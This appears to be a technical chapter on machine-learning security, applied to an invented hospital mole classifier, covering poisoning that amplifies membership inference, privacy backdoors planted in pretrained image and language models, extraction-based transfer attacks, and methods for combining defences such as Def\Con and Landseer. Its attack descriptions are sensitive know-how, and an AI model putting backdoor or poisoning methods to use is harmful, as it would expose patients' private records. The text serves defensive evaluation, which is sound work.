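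**Aggregated usage analysis** is meant to let analysts learn from conversations without anyone reading them. A program summarises each conversation, removes identifying details and groups similar summaries. Analysts see a group only if it includes a minimum number of accounts, such as 50. This can reveal a campaign that uses 500 accounts to send similar requests. But the threshold that protects a patient with an unusual question also hides an attacker who uses only one account, and lowering it to find the attacker would also expose the patient.

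Differential privacy makes this limit exact. If analysts see only statistics with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, and each account counts as one record, the cap on membership inference also caps their ability to detect misuse by a single account. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they would detect misuse by one particular account at most 0.27% of the time. To find lone attackers, they need a separate method that examines individual accounts.

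Confidential computing runs the whole service in a trusted execution environment, so the provider's staff can't read requests while the model processes them. A filter can run in the same environment and read the full text, but the customer and the provider have to agree on what it may release. If the filter releases only a yes-or-no alarm, the requests stay confidential but staff can't check for false alarms. If it releases the flagged text, staff can check, but they also see every request flagged by mistake. In that case, customers also need to inspect the filter's code, or have an auditor do so, because a filter that flagged every request would expose them all to staff. Publishing the code would make inspection easier, but it would also help attackers design requests that the filter misses.

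## Attacks that make other attacks stronger

The tests described so far assume that each attacker works alone. In the hospital's requirements, the employer only queries the finished mole classifier, and the supplier who provides 1% of the training pictures only wants to sabotage it. But the employer could give the supplier an applicant's photograph and pay for help. Both of the hospital's tests would miss this, because the privacy test attacks a model trained on clean data and the poisoning test counts only wrong verdicts.

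### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) tested whether someone who can add records to a training set can learn more about the records already in it. The attacker has the target's picture and wants to know whether it was in the training set. They plant a few records once and can then only query the finished model.

The attacker has to increase the difference that the genuine record makes. Planting exact copies of the target doesn't do this, because the model then becomes confident about the picture whether or not the genuine record was in the training set. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier labels a picture by a vote among the three most similar training pictures. The attacker plants one copy of the target with the right label, one with a wrong label, and a nearly identical picture with the same wrong label. The classifier's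 answer then reveals with certainty whether the target was in the training set. If it was, the three votes come from the target and its two copies, and the right label wins two to one. If it wasn't, the nearly identical picture gets the third vote, and the wrong label wins.

To attack neural networks, the team planted copies of the target in the training data, all with the same wrong label. The model learns to mislabel the target, so the genuine record, which has the right label, looks like an outlier and strongly influences the model if it is also in the training data. For one picture of a ship, the models' confidence in the right label was at least 99.98% whether or not they had trained on the genuine record. With 16 planted copies, that confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models trained on the genuine record and at most 2.4% for the others.

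The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack was LiRA except in the fourth row.

| Planted data | Records attacked | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 copies per target | Random CIFAR-10 images | 7% | 59% |
| 4 copies per target | The 5% of images that were hardest to identify | 0.1% | 43% |
| 4 copies per target | The 5% that were easiest to identify | 73% | Little change |
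| 16 copies per target, one confidence threshold for all images | Random CIFAR-10 images | 0.1% | 43% |
| Half of the training set | All the other records | 9% | 16% |

Eight copies made up only about 0.03% of the training set. The attack does most harm to patients with ordinary moles, who would have been safe in a clean model. It also makes shadow models almost unnecessary, so the attacker needs less computation. Attacking 250 images at once reduced the model's accuracy from 92% to 88%, but an attacker interested in one person would plant far fewer records and probably cause no visible drop in accuracy. The attacker doesn't need the exact training picture, since using a similar one lowered the attack's true positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6.

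The last row of the table applies to two hospitals that pool their data. Cryptographic protocols such as secure aggregation don't prevent this attack, because a dishonest hospital can follow the protocol while contributing bad training data. Poisoning also worked on text. An attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find a secret six-digit number in a language model's training data, but only 230 after the team planted 64 sentences there.

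Differential privacy (DP) limits the attack because its guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one. If the hospital trains with ε = 1 per patient, the employer's true positive rate stays below 0.27% whatever the supplier plants. Tramèr and colleagues tested a simpler defence, a cap on the loss of each record. A moderate cap made planting several copies counterproductive but left ordinary LiRA almost as strong. A very strict cap brought ordinary LiRA close to chance, but it cut the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the attack's success.

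### Pretrained models that leak what they learn next

An attacker can do something similar without touching the hospital's data, by publishing a pretrained model that the hospital fine-tunes on its own pictures. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) altered the image model CLIP so that its loss was abnormally high on 1,000 chosen images. Fine-tuning then lowered the loss sharply for the images in the victim's training set and much less for the others. For language models, they did the opposite and made the model memorize chosen passages in advance. Fine-tuning reinforced the model's memory of the passages that the victim's data contained, and the model tended to forget the rest.

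At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate on ImageNet rose from 18.8% to 50.3%, while the fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed at about 75%. In a small language model fine-tuned on medical records, the true positive rate rose from 2.4% to 93.3%. This attacker has to know the targets in advance. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) describes *PreCurious*, which instead prepares a model to overfit quickly on whatever private data it is fine-tuned on.

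Feng and Tramèr (2024), also in a paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, recovered whole training records. When an input activates a simple network unit, the gradient for the unit's weights is a multiple of that input, so a training step adds a scaled copy of the input to the weights. They used this to build units that respond to very few inputs and switch off after storing one. The stored record survives the rest of training, and an attacker who obtains the final weights can read it. They recovered dozens of recognisable pictures and sentences. However, the altered models were less accurate than the originals, and they tested only fine-tuning that updates every weight.

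DP still protects the fine-tuning data when an attacker supplies the pretrained model, because its proof holds for any starting weights. But the attacker can shrink the gap between actual leakage and the proven limit, which developers often count on when they accept a large ε. Feng and Tramèr built a starting model for which leakage from DP-SGD came close to that limit, even though the attacker could only query the final model. They conclude that ε values above 8, which some real systems use, are unsafe when the source of the pretrained model is untrusted. At ε = 8, the cap on the true positive rate of membership inference exceeds 100% even at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

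### Copying a model in order to fool it

A dishonest clinic that searches for a successful forgery through the hospital's web interface has to send many nearly identical pictures, which the hospital may notice. With a copy of the model, the clinic can do the whole search on its own computer and submit only the finished picture.

This works because adversarial examples made on one model often fool another, which is called transfer. In a 2026 paper on attackers who cooperate, Duddu and colleagues write that transfer is more likely when the attacker has good training data with a distribution similar to the original data, and when the copy has the same architecture as the original and gives the same answers. An attacker can get the last two through extraction. A copy trained on the original's answers tends to have similar decision boundaries, so a change to an input that crosses one model's boundary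 often crosses the other's.

The two attacks can also use the same queries. Someone who searches for an adversarial example by querying the model usually discards the answers to failed attempts, but those answers are useful for training a copy of the model, and the attacker could sell them.

To measure transfer, the tester starts with pictures that the original model labels correctly, attacks each one on the copy, and submits the results to the original. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 attacked pictures fool the copy and 380 of those also fool the original, so the transfer rate is 380/950, or 40%. The hospital's requirement concerns all 1,000 pictures, however, and the attack fools the original on at least 38% of them. The figure could be higher because pictures that failed on the copy may still fool the original, so the tester should submit those too. The tester then repeats the attack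 with a substitute trained only on public pictures. If this second attack fools the original on 22% of the pictures, extraction has added at least 16 percentage points. Real results will depend on the query budget, so the tester should try several budgets.

The hospital's robustness requirement already assumes that the clinic has the weights, and anyone with the weights can attack the model without a copy. Testing with a copy is still worthwhile because gradient masking can make a white-box attack fail without stopping examples transferred from a copy. Transferred examples worked better than AutoAttack against RobustBench's neural ODE model. If the copy produces more successful forgeries than the white-box attack does, the white-box test was too weak.

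### Making non-members look like members

Manipulated inputs can also make a privacy test give wrong results. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, altered pictures to raise the model's confidence in the right label, whereas an evasion attack lowers it. Most membership inference attacks, including LiRA, treat unusually high confidence as a sign of membership, so they can misclassify an altered picture that the model has never seen as a training picture.

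The researchers mixed members with an equal number of altered non-members and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test accepts non-members as often as it rejects members. Guessing gives 50%. With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, the rate was 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and 59.8% on CIFAR-100. A rate above 50% means the altered pictures tended to look more like members than the real members did. The forger knew the model's weights.

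This weakens membership inference as evidence in a dispute. A photographer who accuses a company of training on her work could alter the file before giving it to the auditor, and a company could use that possibility to cast doubt on an honest claim. The auditor should therefore use a copy of the picture archived before the model's release, because nobody outside the company could have fitted the file to the model before then.

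A dishonest vendor could use the same method to hide leakage. Suppose a test uses 10,000 non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% permits ten false positives. If the vendor includes 11 altered pictures among the non-members, and all 11 score higher than every real member, the tester has to set the threshold above at least one of them. That puts it above every member too, so the measured true positive rate is zero. The tester should therefore choose the non-members.

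Gao and colleagues also found a way to detect altered pictures. Raising the model's confidence on a picture moves it to a region where the loss is nearly flat, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is usually smaller than for a true member. They use this gradient either as a separate check or to lower the membership score of suspicious pictures. The check works best with access to the model's weights. They argue that a forger who tries to evade it faces a trade-off. However, many earlier detectors of adversarial examples failed once someone designed an attack for them, so controlling where the pictures come from is safer.

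### Predicting which attackers can help each other

The framework by Duddu and colleagues is meant to predict when one attack will strengthen another, based on whether the first changes a factor that the second depends on. Poisoning can add rare cases to the training data, or widen the difference in the model's behaviour between members and non-members of that data or between groups of people. An attack on a finished model can give the next attacker better data, knowledge of the training distribution or a more faithful copy of the model. The framework predicts that combining two attacks will work if the first increases a factor that helps the second, and that it won't if that factor hinders the second. It makes no prediction if the attacks share no factor.

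The team used the framework to explain results from 40 earlier papers and then tested five new combinations. Besides membership inference, the table includes distribution inference, which estimates a property of the whole training set, such as the share of men, and attribute inference, which guesses a sensitive trait of one person.

| First attack | Second attack | Prediction | Example of the result |
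|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Extraction | No help | Copy's agreement with a CIFAR-100 model fell from 67% to 40% |
| Extraction | Distribution inference | Help | Accuracy on CelebA faces rose from 70% to 99% |
| Data reconstruction | Distribution inference | Help | Accuracy on CelebA rose from 63% to 88% |
| Data reconstruction | Attribute inference | Help | AUC on CelebA rose from 0.69 to 0.74 |
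| Data reconstruction | Membership inference | Help | True positive rate rose from 1.5% to 3.5%, then fell to 2.1% |

In the last test, the attacker replaced part of the shadow models' training data with reconstructed records. Replacing half of the data improved the attack, but replacing three quarters eliminated most of that improvement, probably because errors in the reconstructions accumulated. On a second dataset, the best improvement was from 2.5% to 2.8%, or about three more of the 1,000 members tested.

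Aalto SSG's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), a summary on the research group's blog, describes the framework as accurately predicting new cases, but the evidence for that is thin. By a count of the paper's tables, the framework predicts that cooperation will help in 36 of 37 combinations, so four successful predictions of "help" are a weak test. The only prediction of "no help" concerns poisoning and extraction, and that experiment is hard to interpret. Poisoning also cut the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy from 62% to 34%, which could by itself make the model harder to copy. The share of poisoned data is also unclear, since it is 0.05% to 0.2% in the paper's text but 5% to 20% in its results table.

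According to the paper, its factors are correlations, not proven causes, and its list of them may be incomplete. The framework doesn't predict how large an effect will be and is more useful for ruling out combinations of attacks. For example, an attacker who already has the weights gains nothing from someone else's copy, and one who already has the training data doesn't need reconstructed records.

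### Testing against combined attacks

Testers should repeat each privacy test on a poisoned model and each evasion test using a copy of the model. The thresholds stay the same, because a patient suffers the same harm whether or not another attack helped the employer.

For the privacy test, the hospital picks patients at random, plants as many mislabelled copies of their pictures as its supplier could, and retrains the model. It should include ordinary moles, because poisoning changes their risk most. In a training set of 5,000 pictures, the supplier's 50 are enough for eight copies each of six patients. The hospital should leave its usual data screening on, because a search for near-identical pictures with conflicting labels might catch this attack. It can start with a single confidence threshold, which needs no shadow models. If the employer's true positive rate exceeds the 0.3% limit, the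 candidate fails. Otherwise the hospital needs to run LiRA, with the same planted pictures in every shadow model's training set.

If the classifier starts from a downloaded model, a test that only poisons the hospital's own data doesn't measure the risk from altered weights. The hospital can repeat the test with a starting model it has altered itself, but this only measures how much one known method would reveal. A small ε also protects against unknown methods.

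For the evasion test, the hospital builds a copy of its model through its own web interface, with as many queries as its limits would allow an attacker. It adds the forgeries prepared on the copy to those from the white-box attacks, then calculates robust accuracy.

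## Combining defences and testing the combination

The hospital needs one mole classifier that meets its robustness, privacy and security requirements, so it will probably need several defences. It can't test every combination, since even ten optional defences give 1,024 possible sets before anyone varies their order or settings. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict which defences will interfere with one another, so developers can avoid some bad combinations without training a model.

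### Overfitting and memorization as common causes

In their 2023 survey, Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorization cause the side effects of defences. For example, a defence that makes a model memorize more should help attacks that exploit memorization. The researchers showed, using a small network and artificial data, that overfitting and memorization can each occur without the other.

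The survey lists eight factors that influence these causes. Four concern the data: the number of records, the share that are rare, the number of attributes per record, and how much the model relies on stable features, which stay useful when the data change. Three concern training: how smooth the loss is, how far the training records lie from the decision boundary, and how differently the model behaves on different groups, such as members and non-members. The last factor is the model's capacity, which depends mainly on the number of weights.

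To predict whether a defence will help or hinder an attack, a developer looks for factors linked to the effectiveness of both. If the defence and the attack both become more effective as a factor rises, or both become less effective, this suggests that the defence will help the attack. If one becomes more effective and the other less, this suggests that the defence will hinder it. The table applies this rule to adversarial training and membership inference. A plus sign means that effectiveness rises with the factor, and a minus sign means that it falls as the factor rises.

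| Factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Suggested change in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training records | + | − | Less |
| Share of rare records | − | + | Less |
| Reliance on stable features | + | − | Less |
| Distance from the decision boundary | + | − | Less |
| Difference in behaviour between members and non-members | + | + | More |
| Capacity | + | + | More |

Adversarial training usually increases leakage, although four of the six factors point to a decrease. The method correctly predicts the increase only because an extra rule makes differences in behaviour the dominant factor for privacy attacks. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the dominant factor takes expert knowledge, and they call their method a guideline rather than an algorithm.

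The table also mixes factors that a defence changes with factors that help it work. For example, adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training records. Having more images helps adversarial training work, but the training doesn't increase the number of images the hospital has.

The guideline agrees with most of the published results in the survey, but this is weak support because the plus and minus signs come from much the same literature. One exception is the removal of outliers, which the guideline suggests makes evasion and poisoning easier, whereas experiments found the opposite. The list of factors also omits the clipping norm and the step size, which had a large effect on the robustness of privately trained models.

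### Two tested predictions

The survey's authors also used the guideline to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and then tested them on US census records.

The researchers predicted that training for group fairness, which makes a model treat groups such as men and women alike, would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output. They expected the benefit to disappear for records with many attributes, which are hard to reconstruct anyway. With ten attributes, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 for the ordinary model to 0.95 for the fair one. With 20 or 30, the errors were almost the same.

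Both results fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence about memorization. The attacker reconstructed records from a separate dataset, not the model's training records. The fair model was also less accurate (78% compared with 84%), so its output may have contained less information.

The other prediction was that explanations would help an attacker infer properties of the whole training set. An explanation here lists how much each attribute influenced the model's answer. The attacker had to tell whether women made up half the training records or some other share, such as a tenth. Attacks on three kinds of explanation all did better than guessing.

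For the comparison between a half and a tenth, the attacks were right 65% to 81% of the time with 15 attributes, but only 50% to 60% with 35. They also worked better on larger models, with an accuracy of 48% to 53% for a network with 5,762 weights and 70% to 74% for one with 733,314. These trends match the prediction. However, the test of model size apparently used all 42 attributes, so its largest model should have leaked less than the same model did with 35, but it leaked more.

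The study compared the attacks with guessing, not with attacks on the model's predictions. It therefore shows that explanations reveal something about the training set, but not that publishing them alongside predictions reveals more than publishing the predictions alone.

### Def\Con's four questions

A developer who wants to combine two defences needs to know whether both will still work. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a method called Def\Con that answers this without any experiments. They identify two reasons for conflict. The later defence may remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or it may overwrite the earlier one's changes. The developer answers up to four questions:

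1. Do both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or dataset? If so, expect a conflict. If it changes only certain records or answers, or nothing at all, expect none.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness of the model? If not, expect no conflict.
4. Does the later defence reduce that weakness? If so, expect a conflict.

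Suppose the hospital wants to watermark its classifier before adversarial training. The watermark is a backdoor, a weakness that adversarial training tends to suppress, so Def\Con predicts a conflict. Earlier experiments had found one. But the conflict depends on how the watermark is designed. One team avoided it by building the watermark from adversarial examples with larger changes than the training covered.

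Duddu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on conflicting and on compatible combinations. Def\Con scored 90% on eight combinations from earlier papers and 86% on 30 new ones, which the team tested on images of clothing and faces. A simpler rule, that defences are compatible if and only if they act at different stages, scored 40% and 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The 86% is the better guide to Def\Con's accuracy because the team had used earlier work to refine the method.

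One of Def\Con's errors was to predict no conflict between adversarial training and later pruning, which removes parts of the finished network to disable backdoors. Its developers' own experiments found a conflict. Def\Con probably missed it because adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness, so someone using Def\Con stops at question 3. Question 2 covers overwriting, but only between defences at the same stage. Pruning comes at a later stage, yet it changes the whole model and can remove parts that made it robust.

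Def\Con checks three or more defences in pairs, so it can't detect a conflict that appears only when a third defence is present. It also doesn't account for accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it can count a pair as compatible even if the resulting model misses too many melanomas.

Duddu and colleagues also assume that combining differential privacy (DP) with other defences uses no extra privacy budget, which could mislead the hospital. For a defence applied after private training, this is true only if the defence doesn't reuse the patients' pictures, and fine-tuning or pruning may reuse them. The assumption can also fail when the data is filtered before training. If adding one patient changes which other patients' pictures an outlier filter removes, the training set changes by more than one record, and the stated ε no longer covers the whole procedure.

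### Landseer's 700 combinations

Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of such combinations in *Landseer*. Their software, also called Landseer, packages each defence with the program versions it needs, runs the defences in sequence and measures the result.

Finding defences that still ran was hard. Of the 35 papers the team selected, 11 had no public code and four had code only for tabular data. Another six had bugs that the team couldn't fix. That left 14 defences, or 40%, whose results the team could replicate, in some cases after small repairs. (The paper's introduction counts 11 defences in the final system.)

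The team ran more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Landseer measures a defence's effect by comparing each combination that includes it with the same combination without it. It treats a change in any measure of up to 2% as negligible, 2% to 5% as moderate and more than 5% as severe. It then looks for the smallest combination that shows the change, to distinguish a conflict between two defences from an effect that requires three or more.

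The team compared its results for 15 pairs of defences with those of five earlier papers. The results for 13 pairs agreed with at least one of the papers, including the finding that adversarial training and pruning conflict. The results for three pairs contradicted earlier work, and one of these pairs is also among the 13 because the earlier papers disagreed with each other.

| Defences | Earlier work | Landseer | Possible reason for the difference |
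|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and fingerprinting | Two papers found no conflict, one did | Conflict | Different training method; the earlier experiment without a conflict did not report robustness |
| DP and fingerprinting | No conflict | Conflict | The earlier experiment tracked accuracy, Landseer tracked membership inference |
| Adversarial training and explanations | No conflict predicted | Worse explanations | Different explanation method, data and model |

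A statement such as "fingerprinting is compatible with adversarial training" is too general, because it may be true of one combination of fingerprinting method and model but not another.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the stage at which a defence is applied affects whether it conflicts with another. Watermarking conflicted with pruning after training but not with outlier removal, which deletes unusual pictures before training. Adversarial training also conflicted with pruning, but combining adversarial training with outlier removal improved both measures by more than 5%. Fingerprinting conflicted with adversarial training but not with a filter that cleans each input to the finished model. However, each comparison changes the method as well as the stage, so the experiments don't show which was responsible.

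The results on order are clearer because the defences stay the same. When the team used only watermarking and outlier removal, both before training, the order made no difference. When they added adversarial training or pruning, removing outliers before watermarking worked better. Def\Con's pairwise checks would miss this effect because it appears only with a third defence.

Some of the changes may be noise. The team accepted deviations of up to 3% as typical variation between runs when checking whether old code reproduced published results, yet Landseer counts a change of just over 2% as interference. With over 700 combinations and several measures each, chance could produce many such changes. The published tables don't show the spread across random seeds. In one case, adding fingerprinting or explanations to five other defences appeared to raise robust accuracy by more than 5%. Neither tool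 alters the model, so the rise is more likely to be a random difference or a fault in the pipeline than a real benefit.

The experiments also leave out much that matters to the hospital. They cover one small model and one dataset, and they use standard attacks rather than adaptive ones, which favours defences that can mask gradients, such as the input filter. The private models had an ε of 50, which guarantees almost no privacy, and conflicts at ε = 1 could be quite different. The team kept each defence's settings fixed and assumed that combining defences creates no new kinds of attack. The hospital can use Landseer's results to decide which combinations to try first, but it has to measure its own combinations.

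### A bank with separate approval teams

Those measurements can still fail if different people make them at different times. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional bank, SiloBank, whose developers build a new model for credit card applications. One team approves the model's robustness and explanations, and another confirms that it treats protected groups fairly. The privacy team asks for better protection, so the developers retrain the model with DP-SGD. The privacy team is satisfied, and the bank starts using it. Months later, customers discover that the model rejects financially secure women.

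DP-SGD can cause this because clipping weakens the influence of groups that are rare or hard to predict. The fairness team had tested the model before the retraining, and nobody asked them to test it again.

Cresswell concludes that organisations should study the properties of a system together and form teams that cover several of them. The story is invented, so it doesn't show how often this mistake happens. It also supports a simpler remedy, which is for the fairness team to repeat its existing test on the retrained model. If the bank had tied every approval to one exact set of weights, retraining would have cancelled all of them. A mixed team would have been more useful earlier, when someone could have warned that DP-SGD might harm women and suggested another way to protect privacy.

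### A selection procedure

Cresswell recommends ranking the properties before development begins, automating their tests where possible, and measuring how each defence affects every other property. The following procedure applies this advice to choosing a model.

1. **Rank the requirements.** The thresholds are already in writing. The ranking decides which requirement gives way if no model meets them all. Doctors and patients should take part, because developers may give too much weight to what they can measure easily.
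2. **Measure a baseline on everything.** Train a model without special defences but otherwise as for release, and run every test on it.
3. **Add one defence at a time.** Def\Con's questions can help to choose the order. If two defences go in together, nobody can tell which of them caused a change.
4. **Re-measure everything over several seeds.** Train each version about five times with different random seeds, to see which differences are larger than the usual variation. Adapt the attacks to each new combination.
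5. **Discard any candidate that another beats on all counts.** No ranking of the requirements could justify choosing it.
6. **Decide and record.** Keep the results of all candidates, including the rejected ones, with the exact version of each model, the reasons for the choice and any requirement that the chosen model fails.

Adding defences in a single order can hide effects like the one Landseer found for watermarks. Before the decision, the testers should therefore remove each defence in turn from the leading candidate and repeat the tests. This may also show that a defence is no longer needed.

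### Four candidates for the mole classifier

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is an average over five training runs, except for the proven limit in the last column. A is the baseline, B adds adversarial training, C is B with adversarial training stopped early, and D is C plus DP with ε = 1 per patient. All four answer within two seconds.

| | Required | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
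| Melanomas found | At least 90% | 95% | 91% | 92% | 87% |
| Harmless moles recognised | At least 90% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| Harmless moles recognised under attack | At least 85% | 2% | 84% | 86% | 79% |
| Employer's true positive rate, at 0.1% false positives | At most 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% | At most 0.27%, by proof |
| Extra marked melanomas missed after poisoning | At most 2 points | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
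| Training cost, compared with A | At most 10 times | 1 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

C beats B in every row, so the hospital discards B. Measuring B was still useful because it showed that adversarial training tripled the leakage and that early stopping removed most of the increase. If the hospital had tested only A and C, it would have seen leakage rise from 0.7% to 0.9% and might not have realised how much privacy depends on when training stops.

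No other candidate beats a rival on every measure. A has the best ordinary accuracy and the lowest cost, but it fails three requirements and is useless against the dishonest clinic. C fails only the privacy requirement. D meets that requirement but finds too few melanomas and is not robust enough.

C fails the fewest requirements, but some requirements matter more than others. Suppose the hospital has ranked finding melanomas first, privacy second and resistance to forged pictures third. That rules out D, which would miss 130 of every 1,000 melanomas when the requirement allows 100. C meets the first requirement, but its leakage is three times the privacy limit. The hospital therefore has no model it can release on the agreed terms.

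The hospital could train a fifth candidate, perhaps a version of D that starts from a model pretrained on more public skin pictures, which might recover some accuracy. It could also keep C on an internal system that only its own staff can query. The employer would then lose access to the model, but a bribed staff member or a thief with the weights would still have it. This changes the threat model, so the hospital would need to set a new privacy requirement and retest every candidate. If neither option works, it should keep its present way of diagnosing moles and release nothing.

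The averages also hide differences between runs. Suppose C's five runs scored 84.1%, 85.2%, 86.0%, 86.9% and 87.8% under attack. The training method meets the 85% requirement on average, but one of the five models fails. The hospital will release a single model, so that model has to pass. If the hospital picks the model that scored 87.8%, part of that score is probably luck. It then needs to repeat the test on pictures that played no part in the choice. A score of 86% on 4,000 new pictures would support a true rate of at least 85% with 95% confidence, but the same score on 1,000 pictures would not. For D, choosing the best of five runs would also weaken the privacy guarantee.

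The privacy tests take the most time. LiRA's shadow models must be trained the same way as the candidates, so if those for A take 29 hours, those for A, B and C together would take 14 times as long, or about 17 days. The hospital can skip LiRA for D because of D's proof. It could save almost ten days by dropping B as soon as B fails the robustness test, but then it would not learn where C's leakage comes from.

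### Can one model satisfy so many requirements?

One objection to combining defences is that it sacrifices too much accuracy. Adversarial training, differential privacy and fairness constraints each tend to lower accuracy, and combining them may lower it further. Cresswell agrees that an inaccurate model is useless but replies that companies can't deploy even the most accurate model if it breaks the law. This is a reason not to abandon robustness, privacy and fairness altogether, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up for them, because the law rarely sets a figure for robustness or privacy.

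Others may object that some trade-offs are fundamental and no procedure can remove them. Proofs support this objection. Duddu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a highly accurate two-class model can't be both private and fair. They also describe a direct conflict between adversarial training, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, and fairness training, which brings it closer. In federated learning, Allouah and colleagues proved that privacy and robustness together impose a minimum error.

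Cresswell accepts that improving every property at once may be impossible in some cases. He argues for setting priorities and managing the conflicts, which is compatible with the objection. The proofs rest on particular definitions and assumptions, and none of them shows whether a mole classifier can reach 85% robust accuracy with a true positive rate of 0.3%. Many measured conflicts are between particular training methods and may shrink when someone finds a better one. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, for example, an extra penalty made adversarially trained models more robust and also reduced leakage. But the hospital can't plan on such a discovery, so if no available method avoids a trade-off, it has to choose now, whether or not the trade-off is fundamental.

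The practical objection, that optimizing many properties at once may be unworkable, is harder to answer. Each new property adds tests, and each new defence multiplies the combinations. According to Duddu and colleagues, attempts to build several defences into one training objective have struggled to go beyond two. Step 5 also becomes less useful as the list of properties grows. If results on different properties were unrelated, a candidate would have a one in eight chance of beating a given rival on all of three properties, but only about a one in 1,000 chance on all of ten. Almost every candidate would then survive, and the choice would depend entirely on the ranking.

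Cresswell replies that developers should prioritise some properties and watch for unexpected interactions instead of trying to optimise everything. Thresholds make this more practical. The hospital can require a model to find 90% of melanomas and answer within two seconds, then compare the models that meet both thresholds only on the two or three properties that matter most. It can also run the tests that need the fewest resources first and stop testing models that fail them.

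This keeps the work manageable for a small classifier that trains in minutes. Developers of the largest language models may have the budget for only one full training run, so they can't retrain the model five times for every defence. They have to compare combinations on smaller models, but Landseer's results differ from those of earlier work, which suggests that findings from smaller models may not carry over to larger ones.
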